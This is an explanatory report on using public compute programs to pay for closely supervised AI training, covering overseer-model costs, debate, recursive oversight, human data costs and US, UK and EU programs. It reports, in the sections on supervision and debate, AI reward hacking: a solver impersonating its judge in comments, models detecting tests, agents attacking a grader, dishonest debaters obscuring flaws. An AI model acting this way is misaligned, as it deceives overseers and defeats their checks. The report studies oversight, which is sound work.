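# Public compute programs as subsidies for oversight-heavy AI training

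## What are public compute programs, and why might they pay for supervision of AI training?

A public compute program is a government scheme that owns, buys or subsidizes AI computing capacity and allocates it to users. "Compute" means computing power, which in AI is mostly time on specialized chips called GPUs. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, China and India all have such schemes. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a survey for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, found that academic researchers are still the main users. Governments set up these schemes to support science, help domestic companies and depend less on foreign suppliers.

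Governments could also use some of this capacity to make AI safer. For example, a government could give an AI developer a million hours of chip time on the condition that the developer uses it to supervise a model's training more closely, by checking more of the model's work, with better checkers, before the model learns from it. The developer would not have to take those chips away from its other projects. If the arrangement worked, the public would get a model less likely to cheat, deceive or do damage.

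### How developers train a model, and where supervision enters

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text and at each point predicts what comes next. A program compares the prediction with the actual text and nudges the model's internal numbers so that the right continuation becomes likelier. People choose and filter the text, but nobody has to grade the predictions, because the text supplies its own answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the stage that follows, reinforcement learning, as the one that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. (Kaplan is chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic.)

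In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The scorer may be a person, software that runs the model's code against tests, or another AI model. Developers usually add further steps, such as training on examples of good answers, and call everything after pretraining "post-training".

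Supervision affects training mainly through the score, because the model learns whatever the scorer rewards, including mistakes. If a coding test passes a program that just detects the test and prints the expected output, training teaches the model to detect tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes a more alarming case of the same kind of problem, an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face. By his account, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" responsible for evaluating them.

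Scoring gets harder as models take on harder work. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. Suppose a model rewrites 20,000 lines of a hospital's billing software, more than a reviewer can read in the one afternoon available. A second model goes through every line and flags one place where the new code skips a permission check, and the reviewer decides whether it is a real flaw. The second model is an overseer model, meaning one that critiques, debates, grades or checks the output of the model in training. The method relies on flaws being much easier to confirm than to find, which is true of many programming errors but less clearly true of a research plan whose weakness shows only after years. The method also relies on the overseer model not missing or hiding the worst flaws.

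An overseer model runs on the same kind of chips as the model it checks, so more checking takes more compute. Oversight-heavy training uses substantially more compute than usual to check and judge what the model does. There is no fixed threshold, and the usual amount changes over time. For example, using one model to grade another was a research idea a few years ago and is now routine.

The extra expense is part of the safety tax, or alignment tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system compared with an equivalent one built without the safety work. Suppose training a system the ordinary way costs C and the safer version costs (1 + t)C, where t is the added cost as a share of C. If a fraction k of the added spending goes on compute, free compute can cover at most k × t × C. In a hypothetical $500 million training run with an added cost of 10 percent, 60 percent of it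 for compute, free compute could cover $30 million of the extra $50 million. The other $20 million would go on salaries, expert graders and other expenses. Free compute also does not directly make up for lost performance, such as when the safer model is worse at some paid tasks.

Outsiders have only partial information about what developers spend on safety today. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure covers one company and all its safety work, of which supervising training is only a part. It looks small beside two earlier figures cited in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four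 years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

### What governments provide, and how to count it

Public compute comes in several forms, and the form affects how much control a government has over how its chips are used. In the oldest form, a government or publicly funded laboratory buys a supercomputer, runs it and allocates time on it. The operator chooses the users and can set access rules, but it is stuck with the hardware it bought. Britain's ARCHER2, for instance, uses only general-purpose processors, which are poorly suited to AI research, and Davies and Vipra report that some people now regard it as the "wrong bet".

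A government can also buy time on private machines and pass it on to users, perhaps through an off-take contract, which is a long-term commitment to buy a share of a facility's output. Or it can give users vouchers or credits to spend at a commercial provider of their choice. Some Chinese cities subsidize compute bills directly. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) reports that Shenzhen has a program worth 500 million RMB a year that covers up to half of a firm's compute costs, and that Beijing spends 100 million RMB a year on firms that work on large AI models. Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers and subsidies give public institutions less control and may simply enrich incumbent companies. But vouchers are practical for a large developer, which can spend them where it already trains instead of moving a valuable and secret model onto a government computer.

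Programs often mix these forms. The main American pilot combines government supercomputers with cloud credits that technology companies donate (Nagar and Eaves, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, 2025). Other governments subsidize construction. In 2024, Japan subsidized projects that expanded the computing resources available for AI development (*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025).

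A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and people measure a training run by the total number it uses. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of speed.) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that regulators have come to treat 10^26 FLOP as the size at which a training run deserves additional scrutiny. Programs usually allocate compute in GPU-hours, each of which is the use of one AI chip for one hour. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

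GPU-hours can be roughly converted to FLOP. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. If training software sustains 40 percent of that, a reasonable assumption, one GPU-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s.

The H100-equivalent is an imprecise unit. Nagar and Eaves put the American pilot at 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, and convert this to roughly 5,000 H100s. That implies about 750 trillion operations per second for each chip, which fits the slower of the H100's two main versions. Measured against the faster version, the same machines equal about 3,800 H100s. Neither figure is wrong, but the second is nearly a quarter lower, so small differences between two programs in H100-equivalents mean little.

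### The argument for a subsidy

Economists call something a public good when nobody can exclude others from its benefits and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Nagar and Eaves base their case for public compute on this idea. They argue that universities and nonprofits that produce public goods capture little of the financial return, so they can't afford to buy chips in quantity. Much the same reasoning applies to oversight. A developer that supervises its training closely pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers, and rivals can copy any method it publishes. A company that weighs only its own returns will therefore spend too little on oversight.

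However, the developer keeps some of the benefit. A coding model that fakes its test results is a bad product, and a company will pay to fix that without public help. So the argument supports a subsidy only for checking that customers would not notice or pay for, which is hard to separate from the rest.

Competition makes the shortfall worse. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company whose chips can do capability research, do safety research or serve customers. The starting split is 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Any extra chip time for safety has to come from the other uses, so the company either develops better models later or serves its customers less. A rival that doesn't do this gains ground. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level,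 signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Public chips would give the company compute beyond its own stock, a source that Gan's model leaves out. The company could then supervise more without delaying its research or turning customers away. The relief is smaller for society as a whole because chips are scarce. Gan cites a statement in Anthropic's securities filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity. A government that buys chips in such a market takes them from another buyer and slightly raises the price for everyone.

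A government might give compute instead of money because compute has some unusual properties. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is detectable, that an owner can exclude people from it, and that anyone with access to the machines can measure how much of it a user consumed. Governments also already have the machines and the application procedures. A cash grant for "safety" could end up paying for almost anything, whereas a grant of GPU-hours at least goes to computing, though it is harder to establish whether that computing serves oversight. The paper also acknowledges that many economists prefer cash to gifts in kind, since recipients usually know best what they need.

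The same 2024 paper is the usual starting point for the idea that governments can steer compute toward safer uses. Sastry and colleagues divide compute policy into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Under allocation, they propose directing compute toward technologies that reduce risk, including the risks of AI itself. They build on "differential technological development", which Sandbrink and colleagues set out in 2022 as the principle of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues mention the safety tax as a reason why safe AI might need targeted investment.

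Evidence submitted to *Future of compute review*, a British government review that reported in 2023, had already recommended more compute for academics, including AI safety researchers. Sastry and colleagues devote one sentence to the claim that subsidies could encourage safe development, citing a 2023 paper by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager. A blog post on modeling of this kind, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, favors discounts for developers who pass a safety audit over plain price cuts. The 2024 paper combined these ideas but did not work out a program. It does not estimate how many chips a subsidy for oversight would take, its authors disagree about which of its mechanisms are desirable, and the University of Cambridge, in publicizing it, described the suggestions as "exploratory".

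Later proposals have mostly relied on compulsion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a system of regulation. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would require companies to disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor verify it, and then cap the share that goes to capability research, leaving more for customers and safety. A subsidy is a weaker instrument than a cap because developers can turn it down. But it is probably easier to adopt, because a government can attach conditions to the use of its own machines without first winning new powers over private ones.

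### Two routes

Public compute could reach the supervision of AI training by two routes, and they differ in who gets the chips.

On the frontier route, the government pays for oversight inside the training runs of the most capable models. The recipients would be a handful of companies, each with only one or two such runs a year by the estimate in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. This route applies the extra checking directly to the models that worry people most. In principle, the developer could keep the model in training on its own machines, send the model's attempts to an overseer model on government chips, and get scores back, although it would then be sharing some of its most confidential data. A more basic difficulty is that a company can shift its compute between uses. Anthropic, in a passage that Gan quotes, describes its own compute as "a single, fungible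 pool". A company that receives a million GPU-hours for oversight can move a million of its own from oversight to something else.

On the research route, the government gives compute to universities, nonprofits, public institutes and small companies, which use it to study oversight and to train smaller models. The aim is to make oversight cheaper for everyone. In the notation used earlier, the frontier route pays part of t × C for one developer and one run, while successful research lowers t in every later run by any developer that adopts the result. The research route can also require much less money. Davies and Vipra heard from interviewees that most researchers and start-ups need only small clusters of GPUs for development work, and they list AI safety research among the uses that AI-focused public machines serve well.

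The research route depends on lessons from small models carrying over to large ones, and they may not. Amodei argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about aligning dangerous ones, and compares such work to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If that is right, researchers need models fairly close to the frontier, and this route would be more expensive than the interviews suggest. Researchers also lack more than compute. Sastry and colleagues caution that extra compute helps only where there are people with the skills to use it.

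With both routes, work on oversight can make models more capable as well as safer, because models learn more from a better grader. Gan finds that uncertainty about this spillover matters more than several other unknowns for a regulator who has to set a compute rule in advance. In one version of the simulations, a regulator who doesn't know the technology can leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed regulator would. Learning whether spillover exists removes that whole gap, while learning whether safety research is unproductive removes none of it. The percentages assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so they are not a forecast. But the ranking of the unknowns is relevant to any subsidy, because a government that pays for better graders may also be paying for faster progress.

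## What does closely supervised training cost, and how much of that cost is compute?

How much of the cost of oversight free compute could cover depends mostly on how often a developer asks a human expert.

The cost of closely supervised training has four parts. The model in training attempts its tasks, and researchers call these attempts rollouts. Overseer models score the rollouts, and people judge some of them. Researchers also have to run trial experiments before any of this works, and many of those experiments fail.

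### A formula and an example

Leaving the trial experiments aside for now, a training run costs

cost = N × (g·c_model + v·c_overseer + q·c_human)

N is the number of training episodes, and in each episode the developer gives the model one task. The model makes g rollouts per episode at c_model each, and the developer makes v calls to an overseer model at c_overseer each. People judge a share q of the episodes, at c_human each. Ordinary training costs g·c_model per episode, and oversight adds an average of v·c_overseer + q·c_human.

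In an illustrative run of ten million episodes, each episode costs $0.10 in ordinary compute and $0.15 in overseer compute, and 1 percent of episodes go to experts at $50 each. Ordinary training costs $1 million. Oversight adds $1.5 million of compute and $5 million of human work, so free chip time could cover about 23 percent of the added cost. If the developer sends only 0.1 percent of episodes to experts, human work costs $500,000 and free chip time could cover 75 percent of the added cost.

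The two bills are equal when q·c_human equals v·c_overseer. At these prices, that means experts see 0.3 percent of episodes.

The cost of supervision depends on the price of each judgment as well as the number of judgments. Recruiters now advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, $50 buys seven and a half minutes, which is enough time to choose between two short answers but not to check a long contract. If each judgment took two hours, sending 1 percent of episodes to attorneys would cost $80 million, and free chips could cover less than 2 percent of the added cost.

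### What an AI judge adds to a training run

Some training needs hardly any compute for oversight. If a model has to predict a number and the correct number is already recorded, a few lines of code can score the answer. Oversight takes much more compute when no correct answer is recorded and another model has to read each attempt.

*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) provides the cleanest measurement of the cost of close supervision. It compares two training runs of a model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Both runs used the same data and hardware for 312 steps, but in one run an AI judge also scored whether the model's reasoning was faithful to the documents it had retrieved. The judge added 2 hours and 10 minutes to a run of about nine and a half hours.

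*JURY-RL* (2026) tests a more demanding check for training without an answer key. The model answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. A second model tries to write a formal proof of that answer, which software can verify line by line. For comparison, the paper also reports timings for an ordinary AI judge with 72 billion parameters. The table compares these timings with those reported for a simple rule in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026).

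| Checker | Training step without it | Added time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that compares a number with the known answer | 208 s | about 0.015 s (under 0.01%) | *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* |
| AI judge, for a 7-billion-parameter model | 110.5 s | 25 s (23%) | *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* |
| 72-billion-parameter AI judge, one answer per question | about 100 s | about 80 s (80%) | *JURY-RL* |
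| Formal proof of that answer, early in training | about 100 s | about 200 s (200%) | *JURY-RL* |

These are wall-clock times, which are only a rough guide to chip use. In the 7-billion-parameter run, each call to the judge took 5 to 7 seconds, but much of that wait overlapped with training because the software scheduled the two together. In *JURY-RL*, the proof-writing model was smaller than the judge and produced about 16 times as much text per second on equivalent hardware, so its longer delay doesn't necessarily mean it used more compute. *JURY-RL* also notes that the early overhead of proof checking isn't typical of the whole run. The big judge read only one answer for each of 128 questions per step, and reading every attempt would have taken several times as much compute.

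All of these models are small by frontier standards. The percentages could be higher or lower at larger scale, because they depend on the size of the judge relative to the model being trained and on how much text each generates. A frontier developer that uses last year's smaller model as the judge could have a lower overhead than the 7-billion-parameter run.

Developers can also avoid some of the overhead. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a judge for agents that operate a computer. Starting the judge while the agent was still working, rather than after it finished, cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round. This saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of judging.

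*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the compute used for judging. It uses a probe, a small classifier on top of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, in place of an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts. The probe took 2.33 hours of judging time, against 24.98 for the larger judge. It was trained on 500 sample responses, which GPT-4o labeled for about $2.43. The model trained with the probe also scored higher on a set of science questions, 0.643 against 0.594. This gain is less convincing than the compute saving, because GPT-4o also graded those answers and the probe's advantage may come partly from having learned GPT-4o's preferences.

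If judges cost less to run, compute would make up a smaller share of the added cost. In the illustrative run, a tenfold cut would reduce the cost of overseer compute from $1.5 million to $150,000. If 1 percent of episodes still went to experts, free compute would then cover only about 3 percent of the added cost.

### Critique and debate

In AI critique, a judge reads a second model's objections to an answer before giving a verdict. This adds the cost of generating one critique per answer and of the judge's time to read it. In debate, two models argue over the answer, sometimes for several rounds, and each round adds to the cost.

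In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether the extra writing improves verdicts. They paired stronger models with weaker judges in five combinations, three on 976 programming problems and two on 120 logic puzzles. Their baseline was "consultancy", in which a model argues unopposed for its own answer. They scored the judge on how well it recognized both correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

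Debate raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five combinations and made no detectable difference in the other two (+1.4 and −0.2 points). Where debate helped, the rate at which the judge approved wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. That is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

Most of this benefit came from a small part of the debate. A full debate in the experiment had an answer, four speeches and a verdict, but the judge did about as well when Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and left only the critic's opening assessment. For a developer who wants better verdicts, a single critique therefore looks more cost-effective than a full debate.

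However, debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge actually checked the critic's claims. In the two combinations where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues tested only five combinations, so they present this pattern as a hypothesis. If it's right, compute spent on a critic that is no better than the judge would be wasted.

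That experiment didn't train any models, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Training used competition-style mathematics problems and no answer key. A single model learned both to solve the problems and to act as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each contest eight times. If six verdicts favored the solver, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

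Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, a problem called reward hacking. For example, it inserted comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30 percent of the way through training it did this in about 90 percent of cases. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, so oversight took less compute because the checks were no longer thorough.

With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained with the answer key. The gain of two points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas it declined without one. That matters more, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and wouldn't know when to stop training.

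Adding a critic raises the cost mostly through training the model, because the judge gives eight verdicts per attempt either way. About half of each batch goes to training the critic, so the solver gets half as much practice per step. The researchers also cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the contest stable. If progress slowed in proportion to both changes, a debate run would need eight times as many steps. Training rarely slows in exact proportion to such changes, and learning to criticize solutions may make a model better at solving problems. Still, the overhead could easily exceed the 23 to 80 percent that the table gives for an AI judge alone.

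Extra debate can also make up for a weak judge. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning at length, a rebuttal from the solver restored accuracy to nearly what the normal judge achieved with a single critique. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge. This fits with Elasky and colleagues' findings and means that a developer can choose to pay for a better judge or a longer debate.

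People made no judgments during this training, so q was zero and, apart from the engineers' time, nearly all the added cost was compute. A grant of chips would suit this kind of oversight well. It's less clear that the method would work where close supervision matters most, because mathematics has definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on subjective tasks.

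### Grading the reasoning step by step

A developer can also grade each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its answer. The cost depends on how often the overseer rereads the solution. If a solution has 40 steps, an overseer that reads it once and marks every step costs little more than one that marks only the answer. But if the developer calls the overseer after every step and it rereads all the earlier steps each time, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 steps, about twenty times as much text. Software that stores the earlier reading avoids most of the repetition.

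People can't save effort that way. An expert who needs one minute per step spends 40 minutes on the solution, which costs about $267 at $400 an hour. If experts graded even a modest share of episodes like this, human work would make up most of the bill.

Developers can break grading into criteria instead of steps. The 500 responses used to train the small probe had 3,766 labels, or about seven and a half each. The labels cost $2.43 in total, less than a tenth of a cent each, though they are only as good as GPT-4o's judgment. When an agent uses a computer, longer tasks give the judge more screenshots to read, and *SeekJudge* points out that the amount a judge can read at once limits the length of the tasks it can grade.

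Making the reasoning easier to grade can also make the model worse. Kenton and colleagues had the solver lay out its work in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked below the baseline and then fell quickly, perhaps because the model put effort into formatting that it needed for the mathematics. The judge still scored only the final answer, so this didn't test step-by-step grading, but the lost performance is a form of safety tax.

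### Recursive schemes

At some point the overseer also needs oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes recursive reward modeling, in which developers train models to predict human preferences and use them to give feedback to other models. More capable reward models then help train more capable systems, and the process repeats.

Each level is another model to train, test and run. If three lower levels each cost as much as the top one, they add 300 percent to its cost. If each level instead costs ten times as much as the one below it, all the lower levels together add only about 11 percent (a tenth plus a hundredth and so on), and developers can reduce that further by using models they have already built.

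A weak overseer is more likely to miss what a much stronger model is doing. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) measured this with four games between overseers and the models they supervised: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a contest over hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. Engels gave the players chess-style ratings and used them to predict how often oversight succeeds for a given gap in ability. According to Elasky and colleagues, oversight at a fixed gap succeeded most often in debate, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised model grew stronger.

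Adding levels narrows each gap but also adds places where oversight can fail, so Engels calculates the number of levels that gives the highest chance of success. The calculation doesn't include a budget. A developer with limited chips might choose fewer levels and accept more risk, and free compute could change that choice.

Recursive debate tries to reduce the work of checking an argument by examining only a small part of it. Suppose a claim rests on five subclaims, each of those rests on five more, and so on for four levels, which gives 625 claims at the bottom. The debaters follow one disputed path down, and the judge needs to check only the claim where it ends.

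A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking a false argument into many plausible pieces so that the honest side can't find the bad one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a remedy in which one model, the prover, splits the problem into subclaims. A second model, the estimator, only assigns each subclaim a probability and never has to locate the exact flaw. The prover then has to indicate whether a probability is too high or too low, and it chooses which subclaim to argue over next.

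In theory, this limits the compute that honest oversight needs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that honest debaters can win with computing resources comparable to those of dishonest ones. The guarantee requires "stability", which roughly means that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a wrong argument, but a correct argument may not win. The theorem describes how compute requirements grow but doesn't give an overhead in chip-hours, and an overhead of 100 percent would still count as comparable.

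### The experiments that come first

The formula covers a run that uses a method already known to work, and finding such a method can cost more than using it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other AI companies.

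Including trials changes how much of oversight's cost is compute. Suppose research on an oversight method follows the same ratio, with $13.5 million of compute spent on trials before a final run that uses $1.5 million of overseer compute. If the trials need no extra experts, compute makes up $15 million of a $20 million total. Its share rises from 23 percent to 75 percent, even with 1 percent of the final run's episodes going to experts. The ratio for oversight could be quite different from that for AI research in general, but a calculation that leaves out the trials clearly undervalues chips.

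Kenton and colleagues describe around twenty training set-ups in the DeepMind experiment. When they let the critic write as much as it liked, it won almost every contest because the judge favored long arguments. They settled on a 150-word limit, although this kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Allowing draws didn't help, nor did keeping the critic fixed while the solver learned. Showing the judge two solutions side by side made the hacking worse.

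Testing an unproven method therefore depends partly on compute. More chips let researchers try more set-ups and use larger models, but they still need good ideas and well-designed experiments.

### What developers pay people

Studies of human data costs seem to disagree widely, mostly because they count different things. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimated that paying people to write the training text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training runs. The estimate supports an argument about what writers deserve to be paid, but it has little bearing on the cost of oversight, because developers didn't pay that money and the text was mostly for pretraining, where nobody grades the model.

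In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang come closer to actual spending. They added up the 2024 revenue of the main data-labeling companies and compared it with the cost of chip time for the final training runs of leading models. Labeling cost about 3.1 times as much. The comparison leaves out the computing done before the final runs. If final runs took a tenth of research compute at every company, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, human data would have cost about 31 percent as much as research compute.

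Zhu and Kang also look at two smaller projects. Training MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, took about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 examples, which would have cost $14 million at an assumed $100 each. SkyRL-SQL, a project on database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 annotations worth about $60,000 by their estimate. The data prices are guesses, but Zhu and Kang point out that even if they were ten times too high, the data would still cost more than the compute. For a university group in the same position, a grant of GPU-hours would cover the smaller cost. It could also cover data that another model can produce, since producing that data uses compute.

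The largest AI companies spend much more on compute than on human supervision. Mercor, which hires experts to train and grade models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from makers of AI models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. In the same six months, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). All model makers' payments to Mercor combined were about 6 percent of that. The comparison is rough because Mercor has competitors and Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers, but correcting for both probably wouldn't close the gap.

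Human data may not stay a small share of training costs. Mercor's revenue for the half-year was 70 percent above its total for all of 2025, a growth rate of about 3.4 times a year. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing at a similar rate, about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* predicts that by 2030 developers will spend more than $100 billion a year on data, about as much as on compute. That forecast is based on the free internet running out of useful text, and has little to do with a need for more oversight.

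Human work and compute cost similar amounts for a single training task. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in early 2026, gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that sell them training tasks. Most tasks, including the instructions and the grader that scores the result, cost between $200 and $2,000. Mechanize estimates in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that the compute for training on one task costs about $2,400. It assumes that each run involves 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) at $15 per million tokens, or $480 in total, and that developers use the task in five runs.

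Mechanize sells training tasks, so it benefits if customers think cheap tasks end up costing them more. The token price it uses also appears to be what an outside customer would pay, and a developer running its own chips probably pays less. At a lower token price, human work would be the larger part of the cost.

None of these totals separates oversight from other human work. The same invoice may cover an expert who writes a hard tax problem to teach the model a skill and one who checks whether the model hid a mistake in its answer, though only the second is supervising the model.

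### Expertise and delay

Interviews by Barber and Denain only partly support the view, held by some AI researchers and investors, that expert judgment is the scarce input. One founder of a start-up that builds tasks told them that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that managing them and controlling quality was harder. Companies have to make sure, for instance, that contractors aren't using an AI model to do the work. A grader can also need many rounds of revision before it is robust against a model that looks for ways to cheat.

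Free compute can help with some of the work of oversight. A developer can use it to run a model extra times in search of weaknesses in a grader, or to have an overseer model look for signs that a contractor copied an answer. But someone who understands the task still has to decide whether a strange answer is wrong or just unusual. If oversight often requires such decisions, the supply of competent supervisors will limit it before the supply of chips does.

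Human judgment is also slow. The illustrative run needs 100,000 judgments of seven and a half minutes each, or 12,500 hours in total. That would take a hundred lawyers working full time about three weeks, while a training step takes minutes. Developers therefore usually collect human labels in advance. Elasky and colleagues note that this delays training and that, as the model changes, the labels increasingly describe an earlier version's behavior. An AI judge that imitates the experts removes the wait, but the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

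For a company that sells its models, delay can cost more than anything in the formula. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $626 million a week, according to figures reported by EconoTimes. If a new model would raise that by 5 percent, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $63 million in sales, nearly as much as all the added oversight in a run ten times the size of the illustrative one.

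More chips shorten the delay only when work can run in parallel. Judges can run on separate machines and score thousands of attempts at once, if someone pays for the machines. Debate is harder to speed up because much of its cost comes from extra training steps, each of which builds on the one before.

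## How much compute do the US, UK and EU programs have, and who may use it?

The US, UK and EU programs have enough compute for serious research on oversight, but they reserve most of it for universities, public laboratories and small companies. A frontier developer can use a few machines for free, usually only for work it is willing to publish.

The table describes the programs as of late 2026. Capacities are rounded and based on each chip's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is commonly used for training. Few users reach those speeds in practice.

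| Program or machine | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Main users | Size of award |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, government-funded machines (US) | about 1,800, shared with other programs | universities, nonprofits, some companies | depends on the proposal; up to 12 months |
| Horizon (US) | about 10,000 | researchers who publish their results | 250,000 to 1 million GPU-hours over six months |
| Aurora, Energy Department (US) | about 54,000 | scientists, including some at companies | large awards by competition |
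| AI Research Resource (UK) | about 6,000 | universities, public bodies, small companies | up to 10,000 GPU-hours by the simplest route |
| JUPITER, the largest AI Factory machine (EU) | about 24,000 | researchers, start-ups, small companies | 5,000 to more than 50,000 GPU-hours for companies |
| AI Gigafactories (EU, planned) | 25,000 or 40,000 chips per site at first | public buyers and paying customers | depends on the contract |

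### The American research resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computers, data and AI models that mostly belong to other organizations. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, leads it. In 2023, the task force that planned NAIRR recommended that the government spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. NSF started with a much smaller pilot in January 2024.

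The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. NSF kept it running, and in September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) as its partner. The center's tasks include building a single national portal, training users and coordinating the organizations that supply the computing (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The award comes to $7 million a year and is not meant for buying chips.

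NSF says the NAIRR pilot has supported more than 800 research projects. Bruch's figure of about 900 also includes educators who use it for their courses.

NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside organizations as partners, but most of the agencies contribute data or advice. NASA provides datasets, for example, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology advises on testing. Much of the computing comes from university supercomputers that also serve other scientists.

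### How much capacity NAIRR has

The usual figure for NAIRR's capacity, 3.77 exaFLOPS, is out of date. It almost certainly comes from *The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research center that studies security and technology. Nagar and Eaves also use it. Granted, which sells software for finding and writing grant applications, presents it as current and credits it to NSF in *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026).

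CSET added up the rated half-precision (16-bit) speeds of the pilot's first six government-funded resources, assuming that every chip was fully used. About 87.5 percent of the total came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to retire in October 2024. The other machines together had about 0.47 exaFLOPS, equivalent to roughly 600 H100s by CSET's conversion.

Even in 2024, NAIRR users could have only a small part of that capacity, because the machines were also used for other work. CSET calculated that the time set aside for AI projects came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100 GPU-hours, and to less than 3 percent of the roughly 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP that 3.77 exaFLOPS could theoretically produce in a year. The true amount was somewhat higher, since CSET left out 750,000 hours that the pilot had not yet assigned to a particular machine.

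The current machines are newer. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, list the chips at each site as of January 2026, and Summit is no longer among them. The H100-class chips add up to 1,360:

- 608 on Vista, in Texas
- 456 on DeltaAI, in Illinois
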